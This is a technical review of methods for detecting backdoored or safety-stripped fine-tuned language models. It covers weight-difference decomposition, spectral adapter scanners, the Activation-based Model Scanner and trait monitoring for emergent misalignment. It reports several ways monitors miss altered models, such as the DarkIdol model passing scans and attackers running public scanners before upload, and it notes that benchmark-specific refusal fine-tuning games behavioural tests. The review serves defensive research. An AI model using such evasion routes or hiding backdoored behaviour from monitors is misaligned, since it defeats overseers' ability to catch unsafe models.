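WeightWatch depends on a trusted original model. If the original already contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights removes the evidence. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original's, they still caught every triggered prompt in two of the competition models. In a third they caught 7%, less than the false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

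A second assumption is that the new behaviour lies in the largest directions. Narrow adapters always satisfy it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the recipe behind the five public adapters uses a width of 8, so each weight difference has at most eight directions and the top 20 include them all. The third of triggered completions missed in the weakest case therefore can't be due to behaviour hidden below the twentieth direction.

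Full fine-tuning has no such limit. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. In each layer, the ten largest singular values accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared size of the difference. WeightWatch could still work on such a model, because a narrow behaviour can rank near the top even when most of the change is spread out. The competition models were also trained by reinforcement learning, and WeightWatch did very well on them.

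Petrowitsch and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the directions carry the behaviour. They translated the top four directions from each matrix into lists of words and checked whether a word related to the backdoor ranked near the top. With their best translation method, one did in 11 of 12 cases. But backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of their training data. They point out that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the top directions might reflect the legitimate training instead, which they have not tested.

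They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For one adapter backdoor that switched off refusals, the weights pointed to refusal words as strongly in the control as in the backdoored model. So a direction can be new and related to safety without being part of a backdoor. WeightWatch's false-positive tests used ordinary conversations with altered models and did not include such controls.

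The third assumption is that the calibration traffic does not contain the behaviour the defender is looking for. For the unlearning tests, Zhong and Raghunathan used a language model to remove conversations on the forgotten topics, leaving about 30,000. A defender looking for an unknown backdoor could not do this because they would not know what to remove. In the first version of the paper, Zhong and Raghunathan also left out two kinds of fully fine-tuned backdoor because the models reacted to "2024" or "OpenAI" alone. That was reasonable for a test of triggers, but it excluded cases where this assumption would have failed.

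In *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a summary for the forum LessWrong, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) add that singular directions may not be the right units for describing behaviour, since one direction can mix several behaviours. For example, one direction in Llama 3.1 8B responded to Chinese political texts, programming questions and a request for a Japanese menu. Zhong and Raghunathan also say that inspecting a model this way can't prove or disprove that it has a backdoor, because the traffic may never include the trigger.

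A knowledgeable fine-tuner could influence all three conditions to some degree. The defender keeps the copy of the original model, but the fine-tuner controls the fine-tuned weights it is compared with. The fine-tuner has the most influence over how the new behaviour is distributed among the directions, since that depends on the data and the training. The calibration traffic belongs to the defender, but how clearly the new behaviour differs from it depends partly on what the fine-tuner chose to teach.

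### Attackers who know the method

The paper and its appendices include no test against an attacker who knew how WeightWatch works. Other people had published the adapters and the competition models before the method existed, and Zhong and Raghunathan did not design their own backdoors to evade it. All the detection rates, including those of 100%, therefore measure how well WeightWatch catches attackers who were not trying to avoid it.

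The WeightWatch paper acknowledges that the method is "not adversarially robust". It names one manipulation that would spoil the comparison with the original model and suggests that an abnormally large weight difference would reveal it, but does not test this countermeasure. Secrecy also offers little protection, because the code is public and the directions can be computed from the two sets of weights. Only the normal ranges are unknown, and anyone can estimate those from public conversations.

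Petrowitsch and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test, but they examined the directions themselves, not the monitor that uses them. Backdoored models built to hide from weight-based reading managed to do so, but comparisons of activations and outputs still exposed them.

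## Scanning fine-tuning adapters by the shape of their weights

WeightWatch has to run a fine-tuned model on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations before its alerts are useful. That is practical for a company checking one model, but public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Testing each adapter would mean loading the right base model and choosing prompts, and those prompts would probably miss a backdoor's trigger anyway. The sites also rarely have the training data, as Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026).

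A check that reads only the adapter file avoids these problems. Lelle ran one such check in under a second on an ordinary processor, so a site could run it on every upload before anyone downloads the file. However, most of these scanners need labelled examples. A developer collects adapters known to be good or bad, reduces each to a list of numbers, and trains a small classifier on those lists to tell good adapters from bad ones.

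### Size, spread and direction

Most of the numbers come from the singular values of each weight difference, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which are the strengths of its separate parts. The size of the update is

size = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Two common features measure how evenly the strength is spread over the parts:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

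Suppose a weight difference has singular values 5, 3, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 36, so the size is 6 and the stable rank is 36/25, or 1.44. The shares p are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 1.17. Another weight difference, with singular values 3, 3, 3 and 3, also has size 6, but its stable rank is 4 and its entropy is 1.39, the highest possible with four singular values. Doubling all the singular values would double the size and leave the stable rank and entropy unchanged.

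Many designers of backdoor scanners expect a backdoor to lower the stable rank and the entropy, because a simple rule linking one trigger to one response might need only one strong component. Neither feature depends on the directions of these components, so a third kind of feature measures the cosine similarity between an adapter's main output directions and those of a reference that the developer builds from known good adapters.

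### Thirty-eight adapters on one model

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested all three kinds of feature on 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and fixed the hypotheses before making the adapters. Ten were good adapters, made by supervised training on answers that people had preferred. Fourteen came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. Paul reversed the pairs so that these models learned to favour the answers people had rejected. Eight of them were trained on pairs compared for harmlessness and six on pairs compared for helpfulness. Paul made another ten without training, by measuring how activations differ between two kinds of text and writing that difference into the adapter's matrices, a method called steering. The last four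 were left over from a pilot study.

Paul reports the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the share of all pairs of one bad and one good adapter from the test set in which the bad adapter has the higher score. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. An AUC of 1.00 means that every bad adapter scores higher than every good one, and random scores give about 0.50.

The classifier scored 1.00 when training and test adapters came from the same methods. It also scored 1.00 at telling reversed harmlessness from reversed helpfulness. The direction features mattered most. Their weights in the classifier were about ten times those of the spread features and thirty times those of the size features. Size mainly reflected how long Paul had trained an adapter.

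Paul then trained a classifier on only good and preference-trained adapters and tested it on the steered ones. The AUC was 0.00, which means the classifier ranked every pair in the wrong order. An uninformative classifier would have scored about 0.50. Reversing this classifier's scores would give a perfect result, so the features clearly responded to steering, but in the opposite direction from the one the classifier had learned to treat as bad. Paul describes the result as every steered adapter scoring lower than every preference-trained one. That ordering alone would not prove that the steered adapters looked healthier than the good ones, although Paul warns that such a monitor would pass them as safe.

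The steered adapters did not work as an attack, because at every strength Paul tried, they made the model repeat tokens instead of producing sentences. An automatic safety classifier labelled 99.4% of this output unsafe, but GPT-4o, used as a second judge, found nothing harmful in 300 responses. The result is evidence that a scanner trained on one method can fail on another, but it does not show whether the scanner would also misclassify an adapter from an unfamiliar method that made the model give competent, harmful answers.

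### What else could explain the perfect scores

Paul made all the good adapters by supervised training and none by preference training, so the classifier could have separated good from bad perfectly by recognising the training method, whatever the model had learned. The preference-trained adapters also shared one random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights, while the good ones had various seeds. Adapters trained on the same pairs the right way round, with the same seed, would have been a better control.

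The comparison between reversed harmlessness and reversed helpfulness avoids both problems, since only the data differ. But its test set had five adapters, which make at most six pairs with one adapter from each group. Random scores would put all six pairs in the right order one time in ten. When Paul used only features from one kind of matrix, the AUC was 0.83, which is five pairs out of six.

Another analysis makes luck a less likely explanation. Paul took the full weight differences of the preference-trained adapters and found the axis along which they varied most, without using the group labels. That axis separated the two groups perfectly, and an adapter's position on it was almost unrelated to how long it had trained. But the adapters were not independent. Those within each group shared the same settings, seed and data source and differed mainly in training time, so they were close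 to being one training run stopped at different points. Two such runs on different data would probably end up in different parts of weight space even if neither was harmful.

Paul also tested whether the scanner's score predicts harmful behaviour. Adapters trained on reversed harmlessness complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the good adapters and 15.3% for those trained on reversed helpfulness. Across the 24 good and preference-trained adapters, the rank correlation between score and compliance was 0.72. (It is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

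Nearly all the scores were close to either 0.001 or 0.999, so they worked more like a label of "good" or "bad" than a measure of severity. Their rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance is no better than such a label could achieve. With ten good and fourteen bad adapters, a label would reach 0.85 if every bad adapter complied more often than every good one. Within the harmlessness group, ranking adapters by update size almost perfectly matched ranking them by compliance, but update size and compliance both grew with training time.

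Paul concludes that a site would need a separate classifier for each known training method, plus a general check for anything unusual. Probes on activations also identified the training objective perfectly, using directions almost at right angles to the main directions in the weights. Paul infers that weight and activation monitors are unlikely to miss the same adapters. That would be very useful to defenders, but the success of both monitors on these adapters doesn't show that one would catch an adapter that evades the other.

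### Scanners for backdoors

Other detectors published in 2026 look specifically for backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues read four matrices from one layer's attention step and reduce each to five numbers: its size, its largest singular value, that value's share of the total, the entropy, and a measure of how extreme the individual weight changes are. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters.

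*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps far more detail. It computes 16 numbers for every attention head in every layer, where a head is one of the parallel units that make up the attention step. Lelle uses a single number, which measures how much the size of the update varies across an adapter's 196 matrices.

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents MIST, a detector whose "spectra" are histograms of activations in image classifiers rather than of weights. The defender therefore has to run the model, and also needs a trusted earlier version. The defender first simulates 15 clean updates to learn how much the histograms normally change, then flags any real update that changes them in an unusual way.

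| Detector | Result on familiar cases | Result when conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 100% accuracy in three model families | Mean AUC 0.47 on attacks left out of training, in another team's test |
| Pitzalis and colleagues (Z-PEFT) | AUC 0.999 | Mean AUC 0.94 on attacks left out of training, 0.26 on one type of adapter left out |
| Lelle | AUC 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters | AUC 0.65 on a model with 7 billion |
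| Pasini and colleagues (MIST) | 95% accuracy after one update | 89% after an additional harmless update |

Every detector did very well on cases like those used to build it and worse on others. The figure of 0.47 probably overstates the weakness of the scanner by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Pitzalis and colleagues, who reported that figure, describe the scanner as using five features, but the current version uses twenty. Their collection of adapters also includes only two of the four matrices the scanner reads. In their tests, it scored between 0.41 and 0.64 even on three attacks it had been trained on, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole reason it failed.

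The original result used only 50 harmless test adapters per model family. Flagging none of 50 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%, which could mean 6,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 harmless adapters.

Z-PEFT scored 0.26 on AdaLoRA, an adapter type that changes the width of each matrix's update during training. An AUC that far below 0.50 means the classifier ranked most pairs in the wrong order. As with Paul's steered adapters, changing how adapters are made did more than add noise to the scores. Z-PEFT also scored only 0.64 on one attack when its training data covered many datasets and adapter types. Its published accuracy figures are optimistic because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real defender would not know.

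Lelle shows why a threshold set on one model may not work on another. On the smaller model, the lowest backdoored adapter scored only about 1% above the highest of the four clean ones. On the larger model, changing the random seed shifted the score more than adding a backdoor did. A backdoored adapter could therefore pass even if its maker did nothing to hide the backdoor. A threshold set for adapters of width 16 also failed at other widths, missing all three backdoored adapters of width 8 and flagging all three clean ones of width 32. A site can at least correct for width, because it is listed in a file that comes with the adapter.

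The designers also disagree about how a backdoor changes the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoors concentrate an update in fewer directions, and that the most informative single feature differed between model families. Lelle rejects concentration and reports that backdoors enlarge the update across many matrices. But in Lelle's results for the smaller model, lower entropy in one group of matrices identified backdoored adapters with an AUC of 0.92, and concentration would lower entropy. The two studies used different tasks and examined different matrices, so each effect may be real but specific to its setting.

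MIST can also raise false alarms when a model is updated repeatedly. After one update, it flagged none of the ten clean models for each of four image datasets. After another harmless update, it flagged one or two in ten clean models, while still catching most of the backdoored ones. Pasini and colleagues suggest relearning what is normal whenever clean data become available.

None of these teams tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know about it. They expect that hiding from their scanner would make a backdoor less effective, but call the question open. Pitzalis and colleagues leave testing such an attacker to future work, and Lelle assumes an attacker who picks a single trigger and does not react to the defence. MIST's evaluation covers eight standard attacks, none adapted to MIST.

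The omission is serious for scanners that read only weights, because the maker of an adapter controls all of its weights and can compute the same features before uploading it. The trade-off that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect may exist, but it does not always protect the defender, as shown by the models Petrowitsch and colleagues examined, which were built to hide from weight-based reading.

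### Does safety have its own region of weight space?

All the scanners that read weights learn from examples of particular attacks or training methods. They would depend less on those examples if a model's safeguards occupied their own region of weight space, because any fine-tune that changed that region would be suspect, however it was made.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. Each base model had two safety-trained versions, one aligned by its developer and one that the researchers tuned only on safe answers. They subtracted the base model's weights from each version's weights and took the main singular directions of the difference as a candidate region. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and measured what share of each update's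 squared length fell inside the region.

The share was about the same for both kinds of fine-tuning, so a scanner that measured it could not have told them apart. It was also about what an equal number of random directions would have captured. The region affected behaviour in general rather than safety in particular. Keeping only the part of an update inside it preserved more of the gain in maths, and more of the harmfulness, than using random directions. Removing that part from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers reduced both effects together. The main directions of harmful fine-tuning also overlapped more with those of maths fine-tuning than with those of the developer's alignment training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

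This is good evidence against the particular regions they tested, though some effects were small. In one Qwen model, harmful fine-tuning raised the average harmfulness score only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little harm for any method to remove selectively.

Their claim about activations is weaker. They found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping sets of main directions, and took this as evidence that the two kinds of activations are not linearly separable. But overlap doesn't rule out separation. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two harmless ones produce (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Both pairs have the same main directions, but the sign of the first entry separates them. So the result is consistent with linear probes working.

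Defenders who rely on a safety region can also reasonably reply that Ponkshe and colleagues, who name Safe LoRA and SaLoRA as defences of this kind, may have missed a small group of weights essential to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues selected the directions in which alignment or safety tuning had changed the weights most, but the largest changes need not be the ones that matter most for safety. They acknowledge that even if safety-relevant directions exist, they cannot be identified from these weight differences alone. The best support for such defences comes from the experiment that Springer and colleagues start from, in which weights were chosen for their role in safety. Deleting these weights, about 3% of the total, destroyed a model's safeguards but largely spared its other abilities.

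The reply is stronger for protecting a model than for scanning one. The deletion experiment shows that damaging certain weights alone can remove the safeguards. A scanner would need the converse to hold, that removing the safeguards always disturbs those weights. Springer and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning tends to drift into the sensitive directions, which would help a scanner catch careless fine-tunes. Their argument does not cover someone who chooses a training method to evade the scanner.

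## The Activation-based Model Scanner and the altered models it missed

Even if safeguards don't occupy a separate region of weight space, removing them might still change a model's activations in a detectable way. The Activation-based Model Scanner, which Glen Messenger developed at Google Cloud, looks for such changes. It runs 96 short prompts through a model, records the activations and stops before the model writes a reply. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre processor and requires no calibration traffic or labelled collection of good and bad models. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) presents the scanner as an automatic gate that blocks unsafe models before deployment, and as a way for model-sharing sites to screen uploads.

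### The two checks

The first check needs no trusted original. It uses pairs of prompts that resemble each other in wording but differ in harmfulness. One pair asks how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. There are 16 pairs for each of three concepts, which Messenger calls harmful content, injection resistance and refusal capability. For each concept, the scanner works as follows:

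1. Run the 32 prompts and record the activation at the last token, in every layer from 40% to 80% of the way through the model.
2. In each layer, subtract the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fitted direction.
3. Measure how far each activation extends along that direction, and calculate the separation between the two groups.
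4. Keep the layer with the largest separation.

The separation is

separation = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts along the direction. The pooled standard deviation, s = √((s₁² + s₀²)/2), combines the spread within the two groups. Suppose the harmful prompts average 9 and the harmless ones 1, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The separation is 8/2, or 4. If fine-tuning moved the harmful average down to 4 and left the spread alone, the separation would fall to 1.5.

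The scanner scores a model by its lowest separation on the three concepts. It passes a model that scores above 3.5, gives a warning between 2.0 and 3.5, and rates the model critical below 2.0. For two bell-shaped groups, a line halfway between them would put about 2% of prompts on the wrong side at a separation of 4, and 16% at a separation of 2.

The second check compares the model with a trusted original. The fitted directions of the two models must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. The defender can store a baseline of about 50 kilobytes instead of the original model. This check can catch a model in which harmful and harmless prompts are still far apart but along a different direction. It only works within one model family, because unrelated models have unrelated activation spaces even if both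 are safe.

### Results on fourteen models

Messenger tested seven unaltered chat models, two base models (which have had no chat or safety training), and five altered models. Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A program searched the first 250 characters of each reply for refusal phrases, so the compliance figures measure how often a model failed to refuse, not the quality of its answers.

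On harmful content, the six models that scored below 3.5 all complied with at least 75% of the requests. One was a standard release from Mistral, which scored 1.39 and complied with 95%, so its low score was justified despite its label. The eight models that scored above 3.5 complied with anywhere from 5% to 100%, so only low scores were informative in this test.

Messenger had chosen the thresholds using the same models they were tested on, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Leave-one-out validation partly corrects for this. It sets the thresholds on 13 models, classifies the fourteenth, and repeats this for each model. This gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. Two of the four errors were harmless in practice, because the scanner gave the Mistral model and an altered Llama more severe verdicts than their expected labels, and both complied with more than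 90% of the requests. The other two errors were altered models that passed. The pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out.

Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.546, so models with higher separation tended to comply less. Separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the relationship comes from the low scorers. Among the six developers' models that passed, the correlation calculated from the published figures is only about 0.04.

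### Why the scores are too high

The scanner fits a direction to 16 pairs and then scores that direction on the same 16 pairs. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". Reusing the pairs inflates the score because the fitted direction reflects accidental differences between the two groups as well as real ones.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for activations that contain no information about harmfulness. Suppose each has d independent random entries with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 16 such activations has a variance of 1/16 in each entry, and the difference between two averages has a variance of 1/8. The squared length of the difference is then about d/8. Since the scanner uses that difference as its direction, the two groups lie a full √(d/8) apart along it, while the spread within each group is still about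 1:

separation from noise alone ≈ √(d/8)

Pure noise would score 3.5 with 98 entries and about 23 with the 4,096 entries of an activation in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise inflates real scores much less, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions. The two base Llama models scored only 0.69 and 0.48, so noise can have added only a little to their scores, but nobody has measured the inflation in the models that passed. Choosing the best of many layers increases the inflation further. Scoring each direction on new prompts would remove it.

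Messenger estimated the uncertainty by drawing 16 pairs at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, a thousand times and recalculating the separation each time. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, about the same size as the pass threshold of 3.5. Of the 42 intervals, one for each model and concept, 26 included the threshold. The highest score, 8.37 for a small Llama model, was above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Even these intervals may be too favourable, because every draw reuses the pairs that determined the direction.

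Messenger therefore recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. With the threshold still at 3.5, that rule would fail five of the seven developers' models, including a Gemma model that complied with only 5% of the requests. In the published table, a lower threshold, anywhere between 2.53 and 2.79, would have separated the eight models that complied with at least 75% of the requests from the six that complied less, and would have caught both of the altered models that passed. But that range comes from looking at the results first and is tiny compared with the width of the intervals, so the lower threshold would need testing on new models.

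### Four kinds of altered model

Messenger sorts the models by what happened to their separation and direction.

| Measured change | Models | Separation on harmful content | Cosine with the original | Compliance | Caught, according to Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation collapses | Two Dolphin models and two base Llamas | 0.48–1.38 | 0.38 for one Dolphin model | 75–95% | By both checks |
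| Separation falls and direction rotates | Altered Llama 3.1 8B | 3.33 (original 5.67) | 0.55, lowest 0.30 | 93% | By both checks |
| Direction rotates, separation stays | Altered Gemma 2 9B | 4.54 (original 4.66) | 0.83, lowest 0.70 | 100% | By the second check only |
| Neither changes much | DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 (original 5.67) | Not given | 97% | By neither |

Five altered models are a small sample of the 3,471 that 10a Labs counted, and three of the four rows contain a single model, so the table shows that these patterns exist but not how common each is. A defender can't predict the pattern from a model's label. The makers of the altered Llama and the altered Gemma used the same name for their methods, but the cosine with the original, averaged over the layers, was 0.45 for the Llama and 0.84 for the Gemma.

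Messenger attributes the collapsed separation to missing safety training, because a model that never had any has not learned to represent harmful and harmless requests differently. An appendix to the same paper contains a counterexample. The base version of Gemma 2 9B, which was not among the 14 models, passed on all three concepts and scored 5.29 on harmful content, higher than the safety-trained version. The base version has almost no safeguards. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that attacks from a public test set succeeded against it 72% of the time.

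*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had already provided a likely explanation for these misses. It took refusal directions from chat models and found that harmful prompts, but not harmless ones, activated them in the corresponding base models, before any safety training. Safety training seems to connect this existing distinction to refusal, and a scanner that looks for the distinction can't detect whether the connection exists.

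### The model that scored 5.45

DarkIdol, an altered version of Llama, is another example. It complied with 97% of the requests, compared with 57% for the original Llama, yet its separation on harmful content was only 4% lower. Messenger then measured the separation at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. It never fell below 4.01, so choosing another layer would not have helped.

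The first version of *AMS* (2026) had no behavioural test. It reported that DarkIdol "unexpectedly passed" and suggested either that its maker had mislabelled it or that the alteration had preserved the activations. The scanner could not distinguish a harmless model with an alarming name from a harmful one with normal activations, but a later behavioural test of twenty requests showed which of these DarkIdol was.

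DarkIdol's maker has not documented how they trained it, and Messenger does not claim to know what changed. The most plausible account is that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that recognition and refusal are distinct. It found that activations at the last token of a user's instruction group requests by whether they are harmful, while activations at the formatting tokens that follow group them by whether the model will refuse. When asked whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, the model changed its answer to yes if the harmfulness direction was added to its activations, but generally still answered no if the refusal direction was added. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions differ most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the model DarkIdol comes from. The scanner selected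 layer 16 of 32 for DarkIdol.

The scanner's prompts test whether a model recognises harm more than whether it refuses, because Messenger sorted them by harmfulness rather than by the model's refusals. This is true even of the concept called "refusal capability", in which one pair asks for malware that steals personal data and for a script that organises personal files. Two models that hardly ever refused still passed on this concept. A Dolphin model that complied with 95% of harmful requests scored 4.05, and the altered Llama scored 5.96.

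*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on its internal judgement of harmfulness. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a monitor that reads the judgement could still flag dangerous requests after such fine-tuning. But it is a serious handicap for a scanner of altered models, which can't detect missing safeguards from a signal that persists without them.

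DarkIdol is a blind spot, not an adaptive attack, which suggests that passing the first check takes no special effort.

### The second check against its own rules

Messenger counts the altered Gemma as caught by the second check, but the figures given for the selected layer show that the model passes under the stated rules. The cosine there was 0.83, above the minimum of 0.8, and the separation fell from 4.70 to 4.01, a 15% change, within the 20% limit.

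The paper's justification is that the cosine drops further in other layers, to 0.70 at the lowest, and is below 0.8 in most of them. With an average of 0.84, that is possible only if the remaining layers average more than 0.88. Checking every layer may well be a better rule, but it is stricter, so harmless models would fail it more often. Relying on a single layer is also fragile, because the verdict could depend on which of two nearly equal layers the scanner selects. An appendix gives layer 22 as the best for the original Gemma, with a separation of 4.66, while the comparison with the altered version used layer 33, where the separation was 4.70.

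The released software, *AMS*, has a documented minimum cosine of 0.7. The altered Gemma's cosine was at least 0.70 at every layer measured, so it would pass this check at almost any layer.

DarkIdol raises the opposite problem. Messenger says that the second check misses this model and that its direction is preserved, but gives no cosine for it. The other half of the check compares separations, which the appendix does give. DarkIdol's separation is well within the 20% limit on harmful content, but it is 35% higher than the original's on injection resistance (5.09 against 3.78) and 25% lower on refusal capability (5.94 against 7.87). If the limit applies to all three concepts, DarkIdol fails the check.

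Read literally, the published rules pass the model that Messenger counts as caught and probably flag DarkIdol, which Messenger counts as missed. This does not show that the scanner detects DarkIdol, because a 20% change in separation is about one unit and the confidence intervals are more than three units wide. Some of the error cancels out because both models receive the same prompts, but Messenger did not measure how much. The 20% limit may therefore lie within the measurement error, in which case it would also flag many models whose safeguards are intact.

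### How often would harmless models fail?

None of the fourteen models was a harmless fine-tune. Messenger applied the second check to three altered models and to one original compared with itself, which always gives a perfect match. In an earlier test, storing a Llama model's weights less precisely to save memory changed its separation by at most 4.4%, which is reassuring about compression. But people who download models mostly want models fine-tuned for a purpose, and the false-positive rate on those is unknown.

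*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* helps interpret Gemma's cosine of 0.83. It repeatedly fitted a refusal direction on small random sets of prompts. The cosines between these directions and a reference direction averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90. If Gemma behaves similarly, its 0.83 reflects a real change and not just the choice of prompts.

A real change to a model is not always harmful. Nguyen and colleagues trained copies of the base Gemma 2 9B to refuse harmful requests, using different training methods. The refusal directions of two of these copies had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the middle layers, falling to 0.72 in the late ones. These directions were as far apart as those of the altered Gemma and its original, yet training had made both copies safer. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time against the base model, 31% against one copy and never against the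 other. A similarity in this range shows that two models were trained differently, but it is weak evidence of which one refuses. The comparison is a somewhat harsh test of the scanner, because the two copies were trained separately from a base model, whereas a typical fine-tune starts from a finished chat model and may move the direction less.

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied that more typical case in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, and compared the refusal direction with the original at intervals during training. It moved in all three models, most sharply at the start of training and strongly in the layers near the output. The average share of successful attacks across six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreak wording, also rose from 6% to 61% for Llama 2, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3 and from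 19% to 69% for Qwen 2.

An alarm on one of these models may be correct or false, depending on whether the scanner is being used to catch unsafe models or tampering. Google offers it for both uses, and each needs its own false-positive rate.

### Scan first, then test behaviour

Because of these failures, Messenger recommends using the scanner only for initial screening. Defenders should block or investigate models that fail, then test the behaviour of those that pass, especially where a mistake would have serious consequences. The paper states that a pass does not certify a model as safe. This is more cautious than Google's launch post, which says that users can find out in under a minute whether a downloaded model is safe to run.

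The advice is sound, but it limits the scanner's usefulness. Scanning first saves a behavioural test only when a model fails the scan, and most legitimate models should pass. A basic behavioural test is also quick. The 20 requests that exposed both of the models missed by the first check took two to three minutes per model. For a company vetting one download, saving that little time doesn't justify the risk of missing an altered model. Scanning first makes more sense for a site with 100,000 models, where scanning them all would take about a month on one processor and the short behavioural test about six months, provided that enough models fail the scan to substantially reduce the number left to test.

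People usually argue for looking inside a model because behavioural tests are easy to defeat. Google's post calls these tests "gameable", since someone can fine-tune a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known benchmark and comply with others. JailbreakBench is public, so its 20 requests are open to this attack. Two imperfect tests can still be strong together if defeating one makes it harder to defeat the other, but nobody has shown this for the scan and the behavioural test. An attacker whose model already passes the scan, as DarkIdol does according to Messenger, only has to beat the behavioural test.

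A defender can make the behavioural half less predictable. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes language-model agents that compare two models by writing their own prompts, following up on odd responses and checking whether suspected differences are real. The researchers designed them because a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, and found that even very simple agents worked well. A defender who has the trusted original can use such agents, and an attacker then has no list of prompts to train against. Detection still isn't guaranteed, since the auditing agent of Egler and colleagues missed nearly half of harmful fine-tunes.

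The structural half is harder to keep secret. Messenger describes the scanner as harder to evade than a benchmark, because an altered model must preserve both the separation and the direction, but did not test this against anyone trying to evade it. The code, prompts and thresholds are public, so an attacker can run the scan before uploading a model. Messenger acknowledges this risk and argues that defenders gain more from an open tool than attackers do. A defender can substitute private prompt pairs, but this may do little to hide the direction, since small random sets of prompts produce nearly the same one.

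## Watching a model's traits while it is being fine-tuned

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can scan the finished model, and it can also inspect every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to watch for harmful changes while training is still running.

One such change is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code caused a wide range of concerning behaviour unrelated to code.

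A provider can detect emergent misalignment by questioning the model at every checkpoint and grading its answers, but that is expensive. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) read the model's activations instead and question it only when the activations look suspicious.

### Seven directions and one prediction

The monitor follows seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. Nghiem and colleagues take a direction for each trait from the original model before fine-tuning starts. For harmlessness, they write five instructions to be safe and five to disregard safety, and combine each with the same 30 questions. This gives 150 activations on each side, read at the last token of the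 input in one chosen layer. As in Messenger's scanner, the direction is the difference between the two averages, m₊ and m₋, scaled to length 1:

d = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|

At each checkpoint k, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts, such as a request for an explanation of how neural networks learn, and averages the activations into one vector, h(k). The model doesn't have to write any replies. For each trait t, the monitor then calculates

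change in t = (h(k) · dₜ − h(0) · dₜ) / |h(0)|

where h(0) is the average before fine-tuning. Dividing by its length makes models easier to compare, since activations in some models are about 80 times longer than in others. If h(0) has length 50 and its projection onto the harmlessness direction falls from 12 to 7, the change is −5/50, or −0.10.

A regressor, a program fitted to predict a number, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. To fit it, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on four calibration datasets and measured the true rate at every checkpoint. The model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. They counted answers below 30 as misaligned and left refusals and incoherent answers out of the count.

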